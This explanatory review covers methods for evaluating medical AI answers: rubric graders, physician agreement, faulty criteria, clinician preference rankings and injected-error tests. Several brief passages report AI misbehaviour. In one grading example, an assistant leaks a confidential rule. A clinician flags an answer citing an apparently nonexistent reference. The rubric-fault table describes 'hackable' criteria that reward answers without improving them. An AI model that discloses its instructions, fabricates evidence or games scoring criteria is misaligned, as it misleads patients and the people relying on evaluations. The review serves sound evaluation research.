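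Some errors may not cancel out, because physicians agree more about some models' answers than others'. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians, one mostly junior and the other mostly more senior, grade the same answers from 11 models. Agreement between the groups, measured by macro F1, ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model wrote the answers. Agreement was poor (below 0.6) on 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, which included GPT-5.2, but on more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A comparison between GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore depend partly on which doctors graded the answers.

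### How accurate are graders on a single criterion?

Disagreement between physicians makes it hard to say when a medical grader is wrong. Tests in other fields have criteria with clearer answers. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 decisions, each about whether an answer followed a particular instruction. A decision was classed as easy if four models agreed on it after looking at that criterion alone, and as hard if they still disagreed.

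On the hard decisions, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 63.1% and GPT-4o had 56.0%, compared with 84.4% for GPT-4o on the easy ones. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on met and unmet criteria, so guessing would get 50%. OpenAI's o3 was best on the hard set with 84.8%, but it was also one of the two models that supplied the correct labels for that set, which probably helped. Two human annotators agreed with the labels on 85% of a sample of 160 decisions, so some of the apparent mistakes are likely to be errors in the labels. The models are from 2025 or earlier.

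GPT-4.1 graded much better when it took one criterion at a time and explained itself before judging. On a sample of easy and hard decisions, it scored 82.2% this way, compared with 63.4% when it judged all the criteria for an answer at once and gave no reasons. HealthBench's grader already takes criteria one at a time. The benefit of explaining may not carry over to newer models with a built-in reasoning mode, since Qwen3.8 27B did slightly worse with that mode on in the test by Hisada and colleagues.

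Graders look considerably better in tests that use human labels and newer models. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 decisions about research reports and coding work. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports, compared with an average of 94.5% for human annotators. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% on the coding work, compared with 90.5% for the annotators.

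In one of the errors, a user asked an AI assistant to paste a secret key. The assistant rightly refused, but revealed a confidential rule in doing so. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided disclosing its instructions, but the grader passed the reply because the refusal was correct. Similarly, a medical grader could credit a reply with urging emergency care because it sounded suitably worried, even if it told the patient to wait until morning.

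Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the criteria because they were subjective, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. Good graders can therefore match people on reasonably clear criteria. The weaker agreement on health advice probably has more to do with the criteria and the conversations than with the graders' ability to read an answer.

### The same answers under different graders

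A grader can agree with physicians fairly well and still produce very different scores. *MeditronFO* reports these results, on a 100-point scale, for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI:

| Grader | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

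The last two graders scored the same answers, but their HealthBench results differ by 9.4 points. By comparison, OpenAI's length-adjusted scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on that test differ by less than 2 points. Adding more conversations to the test does not average out this kind of leniency.

A fixed correction can't remove the difference between the two graders, because Gemma was more generous than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for a single conversation but stricter on the 34 consensus criteria. OpenAI's physician verdicts cover only the consensus criteria, so they can't be used to determine which grader is right on the others, which make up nearly all of HealthBench.

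### Mistakes in the criteria

Some criteria are wrong. While adapting HealthBench for Japan, Hisada and colleagues found that more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control were already in the original. One criterion deducted 8 points for a first-aid instruction that a good answer should give. Another rubric awarded 7 points for advice to stop a medication and deducted 10 for the same advice. They also found duplicates and unfinished sentences.

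Some criteria are correct in only one country. One conversation about chest pain was first written in Brazilian Portuguese. In the Japanese version, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. This answer scored 0.51 on translated criteria that still required a Brazilian number, and 0.84 on criteria adapted to Japan. Hisada and colleagues collected 54 replies to this conversation from 18 models. None met the translated criterion about calling for help, and 48 met the adapted one.

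Subtler faults are harder to pin down. The Rubric Failure Taxonomy, or RIFT, is a list of common ones. The first eight faults in the table come from its original version. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, later added the one about weighting, made "misaligned" and "rigid" separate faults and dropped "low-signal". The examples here are for the patient on warfarin:

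| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | A vague term has no objective standard | "Gives a suitably caring reply" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements | "Advises against ibuprofen and names two signs of bleeding" |
| Ungrounded | The grader must check a fact but has no source or reference answer | "States the correct risk of bleeding" |
| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion tests the wrong thing or is too narrow | "Recommends one particular brand of paracetamol" |
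| Missing criteria | The rubric leaves out something the question calls for | Nothing about the patient's other medicines |
| Hackable | An answer can gain points without getting better | A point for every side effect listed |
| Low-signal | Good and bad answers get similar scores | Most points are for politeness |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Advises against ibuprofen" and "Does not recommend ibuprofen" |
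| Miscalibrated weighting | The points do not match what matters | 2 points for the warning, 8 for explaining how warfarin works |

Aich and colleagues report that 10 of 48 rubrics written by experts gave more points to less essential criteria. But GPT-5.5, simulating a panel of five experts, decided which criteria were essential, and the tasks were professional and computing work, not health advice.

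### How many criteria are faulty?

Dixit and Hosseini used the original list of eight faults to examine three medical benchmarks. GPT-5.4 flagged 65.4% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as misaligned or rigid, 40.7% as subjective and 29.6% as non-atomic. It also flagged 97.7% of the conversations as missing a necessary criterion.

The figures were very different when other models detected the faults. Across five detectors, the share of non-atomic criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations with low-signal rubrics from 12.4% to 89.7%. The detectors disagreed about which criteria were faulty, with an average kappa between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the fault. Models agreed much more when grading answers, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88, so they can evidently apply a criterion much more consistently than they can judge whether it is a good one.

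Dixit and Hosseini put misaligned or rigid criteria at 55.9% and non-atomic ones at 11.3%, counting only faults that at least three of the five detectors flagged. Even with that threshold, the first figure is probably too high. Aich and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 540 rubrics, 480 of which contained one fault they had inserted. The model correctly identified the fault, or its absence, in 56.7% of the rubrics. It recognised only 18% of the 60 untouched rubrics as sound, and when it called a rubric misaligned, it was right only a third of the time. A few of the untouched rubrics may have had real faults, but it is unlikely that four out of five did. Dixit and Hosseini had no human labels to check their figures against.

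### Splitting bundled criteria

In their second experiment, which doesn't depend on a detector's output, they split each bundle in HealthBench Professional into separate criteria. A bundle is a criterion that asks for "at least one of" or "all of" a list. They divided each bundle's points equally among the new criteria and had the same grader mark the same answers again.

Suppose a criterion is worth 6 points for mentioning "at least one of A, B, C", and an answer mentions only A. It earns all 6 points. After the split, A, B and C are worth 2 points each, so the answer earns 2. The effect on other kinds of bundle is different:

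| Criterion, where only A is present | Before the split | After the split |
|---|---|---|
| +6 for at least one of A, B, C | 6 | 2 |
| +6 for all of A, B, C | 0 | 2 |
| −6 for at least one of A, B, C | −6 | −2 |

Splitting the bundles into separate items lowered scores on conversations with an "at least one of" bundle and raised them on conversations with an "all of" bundle, as the arithmetic predicts. If the grader had merely become stricter the second time, both would have fallen. On "at least one of" conversations, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores fell by 8.4 points when it graded itself and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded it. On "all of" conversations, they rose by 18.9 points. In 52 of the 219 "at least one of" bundles that the software could split, the answer had exactly one of the listed items, so it went from full credit to a fraction.

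Most conversations have no such bundle, so averages moved much less. Splitting every bundle lowered six models' scores on HealthBench Professional by 0.6 to 2.9 points but didn't change their ranking under either grader. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart swapped ranks under one grader. On MentalHealthBench, splitting mostly raised scores, by up to 1.8 points, because more than half of its "at least one of" bundles are penalties. On LiveMedBench, every change was under one point.

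The experiment shows that scores depend on how the author groups the requirements, but it can't show which grouping is better. If a criterion asks for "at least one of" a cold pack, rest or paracetamol for the sore knee, one suggestion may be enough, and splitting the criterion would penalize a concise answer. But if it asks the model to check for "at least one of" kidney disease, stomach ulcers or other blood thinners, an answer that checks for only one could miss the danger. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide what the author meant.

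### Are expert-written criteria better than a model's?

Faulty as they are, criteria written by people still seem to be much better than those that models write unaided. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The questions cover general conversation, coding, science and safety. Models had to pick the better answer with no criteria, with criteria they wrote themselves, or with criteria written by human annotators who had not seen the answers. These are the percentages they got right:

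| Model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

Human criteria added 22 to 28 points for each of the seven models compared. The scores in the first column are so close to chance because Zhang and colleagues favoured difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better presented.

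One question reads "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" and gives no interest rate. The human criteria required an answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it rather than calculate from guesses. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic under whatever assumptions the answer made, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. A rubric of this kind would reward a model for an answer that could badly mislead someone planning for retirement.

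Generating more criteria did not help. GPT-4o mini was 48.0% accurate when it combined four sets of its own criteria and 46.8% accurate when it combined 32. Bad criteria can be worse than none. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment in which simple model-written rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of judges from 55.6% to 42.9%.

The gap in RubricBench may overstate the problem for advice. The same kind of people supplied both the correct choices and the criteria, so both may reflect shared preferences that have little to do with quality. Across the five automatic methods Zhang and colleagues examined, the models' criteria covered only 26% to 54% of the human ones. On moral dilemmas, however, Zhu and Lazar found that leading models covered most of the experts' points. The two studies differed in topic, prompts and strictness of matching, so their results don't contradict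 each other, but neither gives a general figure for how well models write criteria.

Models do well when they start from expert criteria. For the Japanese benchmark, GPT-5.5 searched Japanese sources and proposed changes to HealthBench's criteria. Specialists accepted its version for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote only 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then approved 93.6% without changes. The model tended to add conditions, while the physicians removed unsuitable criteria, split bundled ones and changed the points. A few of the model's mistakes were easy to overlook, such as naming a Japanese institution that did not offer the relevant service.

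### What are expert criteria worth when answers surpass the experts?

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that HealthBench's physicians could improve answers from the September 2024 models but not from the April 2025 models. It may therefore seem odd to have physicians write the scoring criteria.

Physicians can write a useful rubric even for answers better than their own, because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. A physician with a few minutes to reply may forget to ask about other medicines, but the same physician probably won't forget when writing a rubric with more time and a colleague to check it. Many criteria also describe a minimum that will still apply however much AI improves. For example, a reply to a patient with back pain and numbness around the groin is bad if it doesn't send them to an emergency department.

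Rubric scores become harder to interpret above that minimum. The 87-year-old with heart failure was taking a drug that caused the swelling her other drug was meant to treat. If a rubric writer had missed this, the criteria might have given points for raising the dose of the second drug, and a model that spotted the real cause would have scored lower than one that didn't. From the score alone, a reader can't distinguish a model's mistake from an insight the rubric writer lacked, and this ambiguity becomes more common as models improve.

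Lost points can still help experts find faulty criteria. All 54 replies about chest pain failed the criterion on calling for help, and the criterion was at fault. Physicians could routinely review any criterion that the strongest models keep failing and correct it where the evidence supports the models' answers. They would have to check the evidence each time, because models trained on similar text can make the same mistake. The review would miss errors that the models and physicians share, because answers lose no points for them.

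## What do experts' choices between two answers measure?

In a pairwise preference test, experts choose between two answers without set criteria, so faulty criteria aren't a problem. But the choice alone doesn't show whether an expert found the preferred answer safer, more complete or just easier to read.

### Turning choices into a ranking

Researchers usually blind the comparison by hiding the models' names and showing the two answers in random order. Full blinding is difficult because the writing can still hint at which model produced it. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the files they gave to experts, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok.

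The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each AI model a score and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a comparison. Software finds the scores that make the experts' actual choices most probable. With only two models, if A wins three comparisons out of four, its score must be 1.10 higher than the other's, because 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.10) = 0.75.

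If B also beats C three times out of four, A is 2.20 ahead of C. The formula predicts that A would beat C 90% of the time, even if no expert compared them. This is useful when a study has a dozen models, which form 66 pairs.

The prediction relies on using a single score for each model across all kinds of questions. If model A is better on heart disease and model B is better on children's illnesses, their scores will depend on how many questions of each kind the experts happened to see.

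### What reasons do experts give?

In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, an early study of experts' reasons, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields, including law, economics and biology, to compare answers to questions from Reddit. Some pairs had two human answers, and others had one human answer and one from GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each pair and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice. They preferred GPT-3's answer 62% of the time overall, but 90% of the time in law and economics and only 24% in history, where the human answers were much longer.

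Xu and colleagues compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 that non-experts had written for an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the non-experts 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and 6 non-experts. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups. The comparison is rough because the two groups judged answers to different questions, but experts seem to notice errors and omissions that other readers miss. Two members of the team, Song and Iyyer, later helped build VeriScore, which measures only factual accuracy.

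In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected clinicians' reasons for their choices between answers. On the MedArena website, a clinician enters a medical question, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and then prefers one, declares a tie or rejects both. By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 such choices among 12 models. Only about a third of their questions asked for the kind of medical knowledge that exams test. Another third were about treatment, and about a fifth were about diagnosing a case.

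Clinicians gave a reason for 153 of the choices. About a third of the reasons concerned depth and detail, about a fifth accuracy and clinical validity, and about a tenth references or up-to-date guidelines. For questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned clarity and presentation.

If both answers are accurate, accuracy can't be the reason for choosing between them, so these choices don't show that clinicians care more about detail than accuracy. The 153 reasons also come from only the tenth of choices where someone wrote one, and GPT-4o mini sorted them into categories.

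### What can a choice capture that a list of criteria can't?

Some of the reasons clinicians gave on MedArena would have been hard to anticipate in a rubric. One clinician rejected an answer because it cited a reference that didn't seem to exist. Another preferred the answer that considered that the patient might have psoriasis. A third found one answer unwieldy and wanted a brief one, though clinicians generally preferred detail.

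Reading two answers side by side can also expose an omission. An expert might accept a reply that tells someone with worsening back pain to call a doctor, then notice from the other reply that it should also have asked about numbness around the groin. The comparison can't expose an omission that both replies share. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, an expert preferred an explanation of baldness that covered hormones and environment over one that covered only hormones. The expert remarked that both had left out genetics, but the recorded choice showed only a win for the first answer.

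Choosing between two answers also lets the expert weigh competing goals for a particular patient. For the 87-year-old who often missed her pills, a doctor could prefer a plan with fewer drugs without first deciding how many points to give for simplicity.

Some evidence suggests that experts are better at comparing than at scoring. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* collected both rubric scores and preferences from the same experts on the same items. The preferences recovered the intended order of quality far more reliably and took less work to collect, and the same was true when language models did the judging. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services, so it has an interest in which methods developers adopt. The result also concerns ranking answers, the task comparisons are designed for, and does not show that the best answer was good enough to use.

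### How often do experts agree, and how much does a loss mean?

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal memo or a nursing report. On 220 of the tasks, experts from the relevant occupation compared AI models' work with another professional's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

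Patwardhan and colleagues recorded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. For two verdicts H₁ and H₂ on the same piece of work, they defined

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie and a win count as half in agreement. The experts' average agreement was 71%, while an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 66% of the time. Two people choosing wins and losses by tossing coins would score 50%, so 71% is well short of consensus even though the experts had an hour to think. Physicians also disagree often about single criteria, so replacing a rubric with a comparison does not remove the problem.

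Xu and colleagues argue that experts who value completeness and brevity differently will prefer different answers without either being wrong, and they advise against asking for one overall verdict. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) gives some support for asking separate questions. Clinicians in the study agreed with one another more about which answer was safer than about which was better overall.

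A win rate counts all losses equally, though a loss can mean anything from a weaker layout to a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. The most common verdict was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but not as good. The experts judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the verdicts. This includes the roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category that covers wrong diagnoses and advice likely to cause physical harm. In 23% of the verdicts, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the professional's.

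Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* still uses blind comparison to rank newer models on GDPval's tasks. It scores them with Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts both models' scores after each comparison. In MedArena, Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings gave very similar results.

### Do clinicians prefer the safer models?

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Preferred, Not Safer* that clinicians' preferences are a poor guide to safety. They use an unusually large set of judgments from MOOVE, an evaluation platform on which more than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers count a rating of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or was unsafe.

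The published table covers 12 of the models, in order of preference:

| Rank | Model | Bradley-Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| 3 | DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| 5 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| 6 | Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
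| 7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| 8 | MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| 9 | Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| 10 | Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 11 | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| 12 | GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The gap between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70B looks alarming. Their scores differ by 0.82 − (−0.53) = 1.35, so the chance that a clinician would prefer gpt-oss-120b is

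1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.35) = 0.79

The model that clinicians preferred failed 18.0% of its harmlessness ratings, compared with 6.8% for Llama, so a hospital choosing by clinicians' preferences would apparently have chosen the more harmful model.

Elhassan and colleagues present it as a general pattern that the models clinicians preferred tended to fail more often on harmlessness. Their figure gives a correlation of −0.61 between a model's preference rank and its rate of harmlessness failures. The correlation is negative because rank 1 is the most preferred.

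The numbers in their table don't support this. For the 12 models listed, the correlation is +0.11, or +0.06 if the failure rates are also converted to ranks. Both are close to zero and slightly positive rather than negative. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference. Even if it were the most preferred model and failed most often, the correlation between ranks would only fall to about −0.16, while the figure gives −0.64. The printed values may come from an earlier version of the data, since the team's workshop paper, *I Can’t Believe It’s Not Safer*, used 18,685 choices.

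The table doesn't fully support some of the study's other statements either. To illustrate the danger of following preferences, Elhassan and colleagues compare gpt-oss-120b's failure rate of 18.0% with 7.2% for "a more conservative model". Clinicians ranked that model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, second, and its score's margin of error overlaps with the leader's. They also write that some of the most preferred models have negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, but the only negative average in the table is for the accuracy of Qwen-VL Max, which ranked ninth.

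The models received different cases, so a correlation near zero is less worrying than it would otherwise be. The models tested varied by specialty, and those that could read images received more of the hardest cases. Among answers about electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 0.5% in endocrinology. A model's overall failure rate therefore depends heavily on which cases it received.

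Differences in the cases each model answered could hide a link between preference and safety, even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. Suppose one model mostly read electrocardiograms and failed very often, but the models it was compared with did even worse on the same recordings. Clinicians would still choose its answers in most comparisons. Another model could lose most of its comparisons on easy endocrinology questions and hardly ever fail.

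The comparison between gpt-oss-120b and Llama has the same weakness. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that their table can't show which models are safer, so it also can't show whether clinicians prefer the less safe ones.

The study comes from a laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL that also develops the Meditron medical models (Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues, 2026, *Fully Open Meditron*). A low-ranked developer might benefit if preference rankings lost influence. But the Meditron model in the table also had more harmlessness failures than the ordinary version of Llama, so the safety figures don't make it look better.

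### Do clinicians choose the answer they rate as safer?

Individual pairs give better evidence because both answers address the same case and the same clinician rated both. Elhassan and colleagues had complete data for 5,168 pairs, about a fifth of the total. They report how often the chosen answer had a lower rating than the rejected one, and how often its rating was no higher. Subtracting one figure from the other gives the share of ties:

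| | Harmlessness | Accuracy | Handling uncertainty | Clinical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer rated higher | 54.0% | 61.0% | 54.7% | 58.5% |
| Both rated the same | 42.0% | 36.9% | 41.3% | 39.1% |
| Chosen answer rated lower | 4.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46.0% of choices carry "no positive safety signal" on harmlessness. Nearly all of these are ties. If two answers seem equally harmless, choosing the clearer or more useful one makes sense and doesn't put anyone at risk.

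When clinicians rated the two answers differently on harmlessness, they chose the more harmless one 54.0 ÷ (54.0 + 4.0) = 93% of the time, and the equivalent figure for accuracy was 97%. With all the safety-related qualities taken together, the chosen answer had no advantage in only 19.8% of pairs. Clinicians rarely preferred an answer that they themselves considered more dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the study's title.

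The agreement between clinicians' choices and their ratings may be partly artificial. A clinician who likes an answer may rate it more generously on everything, including harmlessness. Each clinician also both chose and rated the answers, so a danger that a clinician overlooked would affect neither the choice nor the ratings. Clinicians agreed only moderately with one another on harmlessness and less on accuracy, which suggests that they overlook some dangers or judge them differently.

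A tie also doesn't necessarily mean that both answers are safe. Both might deserve a score of −2, and the published rates don't separate such ties from ties between two safe answers.

### How much do length and style matter?

People have long worried that longer, smoother answers get chosen for the wrong reasons. In the 2023 study by Xu and colleagues, picking the longer answer matched the experts' choice 68% of the time. GPT-3, after training on about 12,000 human preferences, matched it 69% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. Length was nearly as good a predictor as the trained model, though longer answers may often have been more complete.

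Elhassan and colleagues tested three groups of features to see which best predicted clinicians' choices. They measured success with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 if the features do no better than guessing and approaches 1 as the predictions become certain and correct:

| Features | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Differences in harmlessness and accuracy ratings | 0.551 |
| Refusing to answer, or referring the patient to more urgent care | 0.0002 |
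| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| All of them together | 0.731 |

They call the third group "surface" features and conclude that these explain slightly more of the choices than safety does. But completeness is hardly a surface feature of medical advice, since leaving out the instruction to go to an emergency department makes an answer dangerous. Completeness is also the largest of HealthBench's five axes. The published results don't show how well length alone predicts a choice, so they can't show that clinicians are choosing based on style.

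Most of what either group explains could also be explained by the other. Adding everything else to the harmlessness and accuracy ratings raises the pseudo-R² by 0.18, and adding those two ratings last raises it by about 0.14. The overlap probably arises because good answers tend to be safe, accurate, clear and complete at once. Refusals and urgent referrals predict almost nothing, but they were rare, and software identified them with simple rules.

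Wu and colleagues took a more direct approach on MedArena. They added measurable features of style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is the difference between the two answers on one feature, such as length or the amount of bold text, and each w measures how strongly that feature affects the choice. The scores a and b then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style.

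Preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. But length had no clear effect once the formula included the other features and the models' scores. Bold text made an answer more likely to win, and lists made it less likely. The models' ratings before and after adjusting for style had a correlation of 0.96, so Wu and colleagues conclude that style doesn't significantly affect the ranking.

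That conclusion is broadly right about the order of the models, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost first place after the adjustment. Correlation is also a poor measure of the size of the gaps. In the published ratings, the adjustment reduced the gap between Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 257 points to 161. The margins of error are wide, but style may account for a good part of that lead.

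Style may also have influenced clinicians' choices because they spent little time on each one. Two answers of typical length contain more than 8,000 characters, which would take about five minutes to read carefully, but the median time per choice was 55 seconds. Unless they read much of the text while it was still appearing on screen, most clinicians must have skimmed, and bold text makes skimming easier. Clinicians who skimmed may have chosen without noticing an error in the details.

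The two medical studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues asked whether formatting changes the ranking of models, while Elhassan and colleagues asked what predicts individual choices and counted completeness as style. If all the models format their answers similarly, formatting can sway many individual choices without changing the ranking much. MedArena tests formatting more cleanly, but it has no safety ratings, and Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may favour persuasive answers that are wrong. Together, the studies suggest that style has a real but limited effect. Neither shows that it regularly leads clinicians to choose a more harmful answer.

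It may never be possible to separate style from quality entirely. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that a taste for long or confident answers is hard to distinguish from a genuine preference. For some work, presentation is part of the quality. GPT-5 lost comparisons on GDPval mainly because of its formatting, and a prompt telling it to check its files more carefully raised its win rate by five percentage points. A client may reasonably care whether a memo is readable, but bad advice can harm a patient even when it is well formatted.

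### Can safety ratings correct a preference ranking?

Elhassan and colleagues propose a ranking in which safety ratings override preferences. If a clinician prefers answer A but rates B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, the researchers count the choice as a win for B. They then refit the Bradley-Terry model, and report that several cautious models moved up and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones moved down.

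The correction would reverse at most 6.1% of the choices among pairs with complete ratings, since the chosen answer was rated less harmless in 4.0% of those pairs and less accurate in 2.1%. Such a small change can still reorder models with close scores, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma, which differ by only 0.01. A change in their order would be weak evidence about which is safer.

The rule also fails when harmlessness and accuracy conflict. Suppose A is more accurate and B is more harmless. Whichever answer the clinician prefers after weighing the two qualities, the rule gives the win to the other, because the other is better on one of them. Putting harmlessness first and using accuracy only to break ties would avoid this, but it would favour a vague answer over a slightly riskier one that might help the patient more.

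No rule for reversing choices can handle a pair in which both answers are dangerous, because one of them still wins or the pair counts as a tie. Elhassan and colleagues also recommend reporting failure rates directly, which would count both answers as failures. Evaluators would need to give every model the same cases to make those rates comparable.

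## Which errors does each method miss?

A researcher can find errors that a method misses by putting one known error into an answer and seeing whether the score falls. Nothing else changes, so differences in style or case difficulty can't explain the result. *When Rubrics Fail*, from a team at the University of Oxford, applies this test to the rubrics of HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. The team then tried a claim check on errors that the rubrics had missed.

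### Thirteen kinds of error

The team drew 13 kinds of error from research on medical chatbots and revised the list with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 generated the original answers. Two other models identified which errors could be added to each answer, since an answer that mentions no drug can't contain a wrong dose. Another model then inserted a single error without access to the rubric. Software checked that the edit was small, and one more model checked that the error was present, read naturally and could affect the patient's care. This produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench.

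Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers for each pair. In 80.3% of these 234 reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management (treatment and follow-up). The last column of the table gives this percentage for each error type, based on 18 reviews per type.

| Injected error | What the altered answer does | Could change diagnosis or management |
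|---|---|---|
| Dosage error | Gives the right drug in the wrong amount or on the wrong schedule | 100% |
| Threshold error | Gives the right action but the wrong number for deciding when to take it | 100% |
| Under-triage | Tells someone who needs prompt care to wait | 100% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a treatment that is dangerous for this patient | 94% |
| Treatment error | Recommends a treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% |
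| Omission | Leaves out an important step or safeguard | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 78% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition that nothing has confirmed | 72% |
| Over-triage | Sends someone with a minor problem to urgent care | 72% |
| Overconfidence | States a possibility as a certainty | 67% |
| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding about one group to everyone | 67% |
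| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for a fact or test it needs | 56% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | 50% |

The reviewers were unanimous about doses, thresholds and under-triage, but overall, paired reviewers agreed only 69% of the time, compared with the 68% expected if each had said yes at random in 80% of cases. Much of the disagreement was about errors that make a claim more persuasive without changing the advice. One altered answer about hair transplants cited an invented registry of more than 15,000 cases to support a figure that was already correct. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

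The reviewers saw the altered passage highlighted. Their verdicts therefore show how much the errors matter, but not whether clinicians would have spotted them.

### How often does the rubric score fall?

The team scored both answers in each pair with the benchmark's own rubric and summarised the results as a paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = (pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

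A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 means the rubric separates the two answers no better than chance.

| Benchmark | Original scores higher | Tie | Altered answer scores higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Most pairs tied on all three benchmarks, so the usual effect of an injected error on the score was nothing at all.

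Some of the other results are probably noise from the grader. When GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench pairs again, the outcome changed for 13%. If this noise favours each answer equally often, it could explain all of the altered answers' wins and about as many of the original answers' wins. Subtracting the altered answers' wins from the original answers' wins suggests that the rubrics caught about 20% of the errors on HealthBench, 9% on LiveMedBench and 3% on HealthBench Professional. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the rubric itself sometimes favours the altered answer. For example, a criterion that rewards citing evidence could give points for an invented study.

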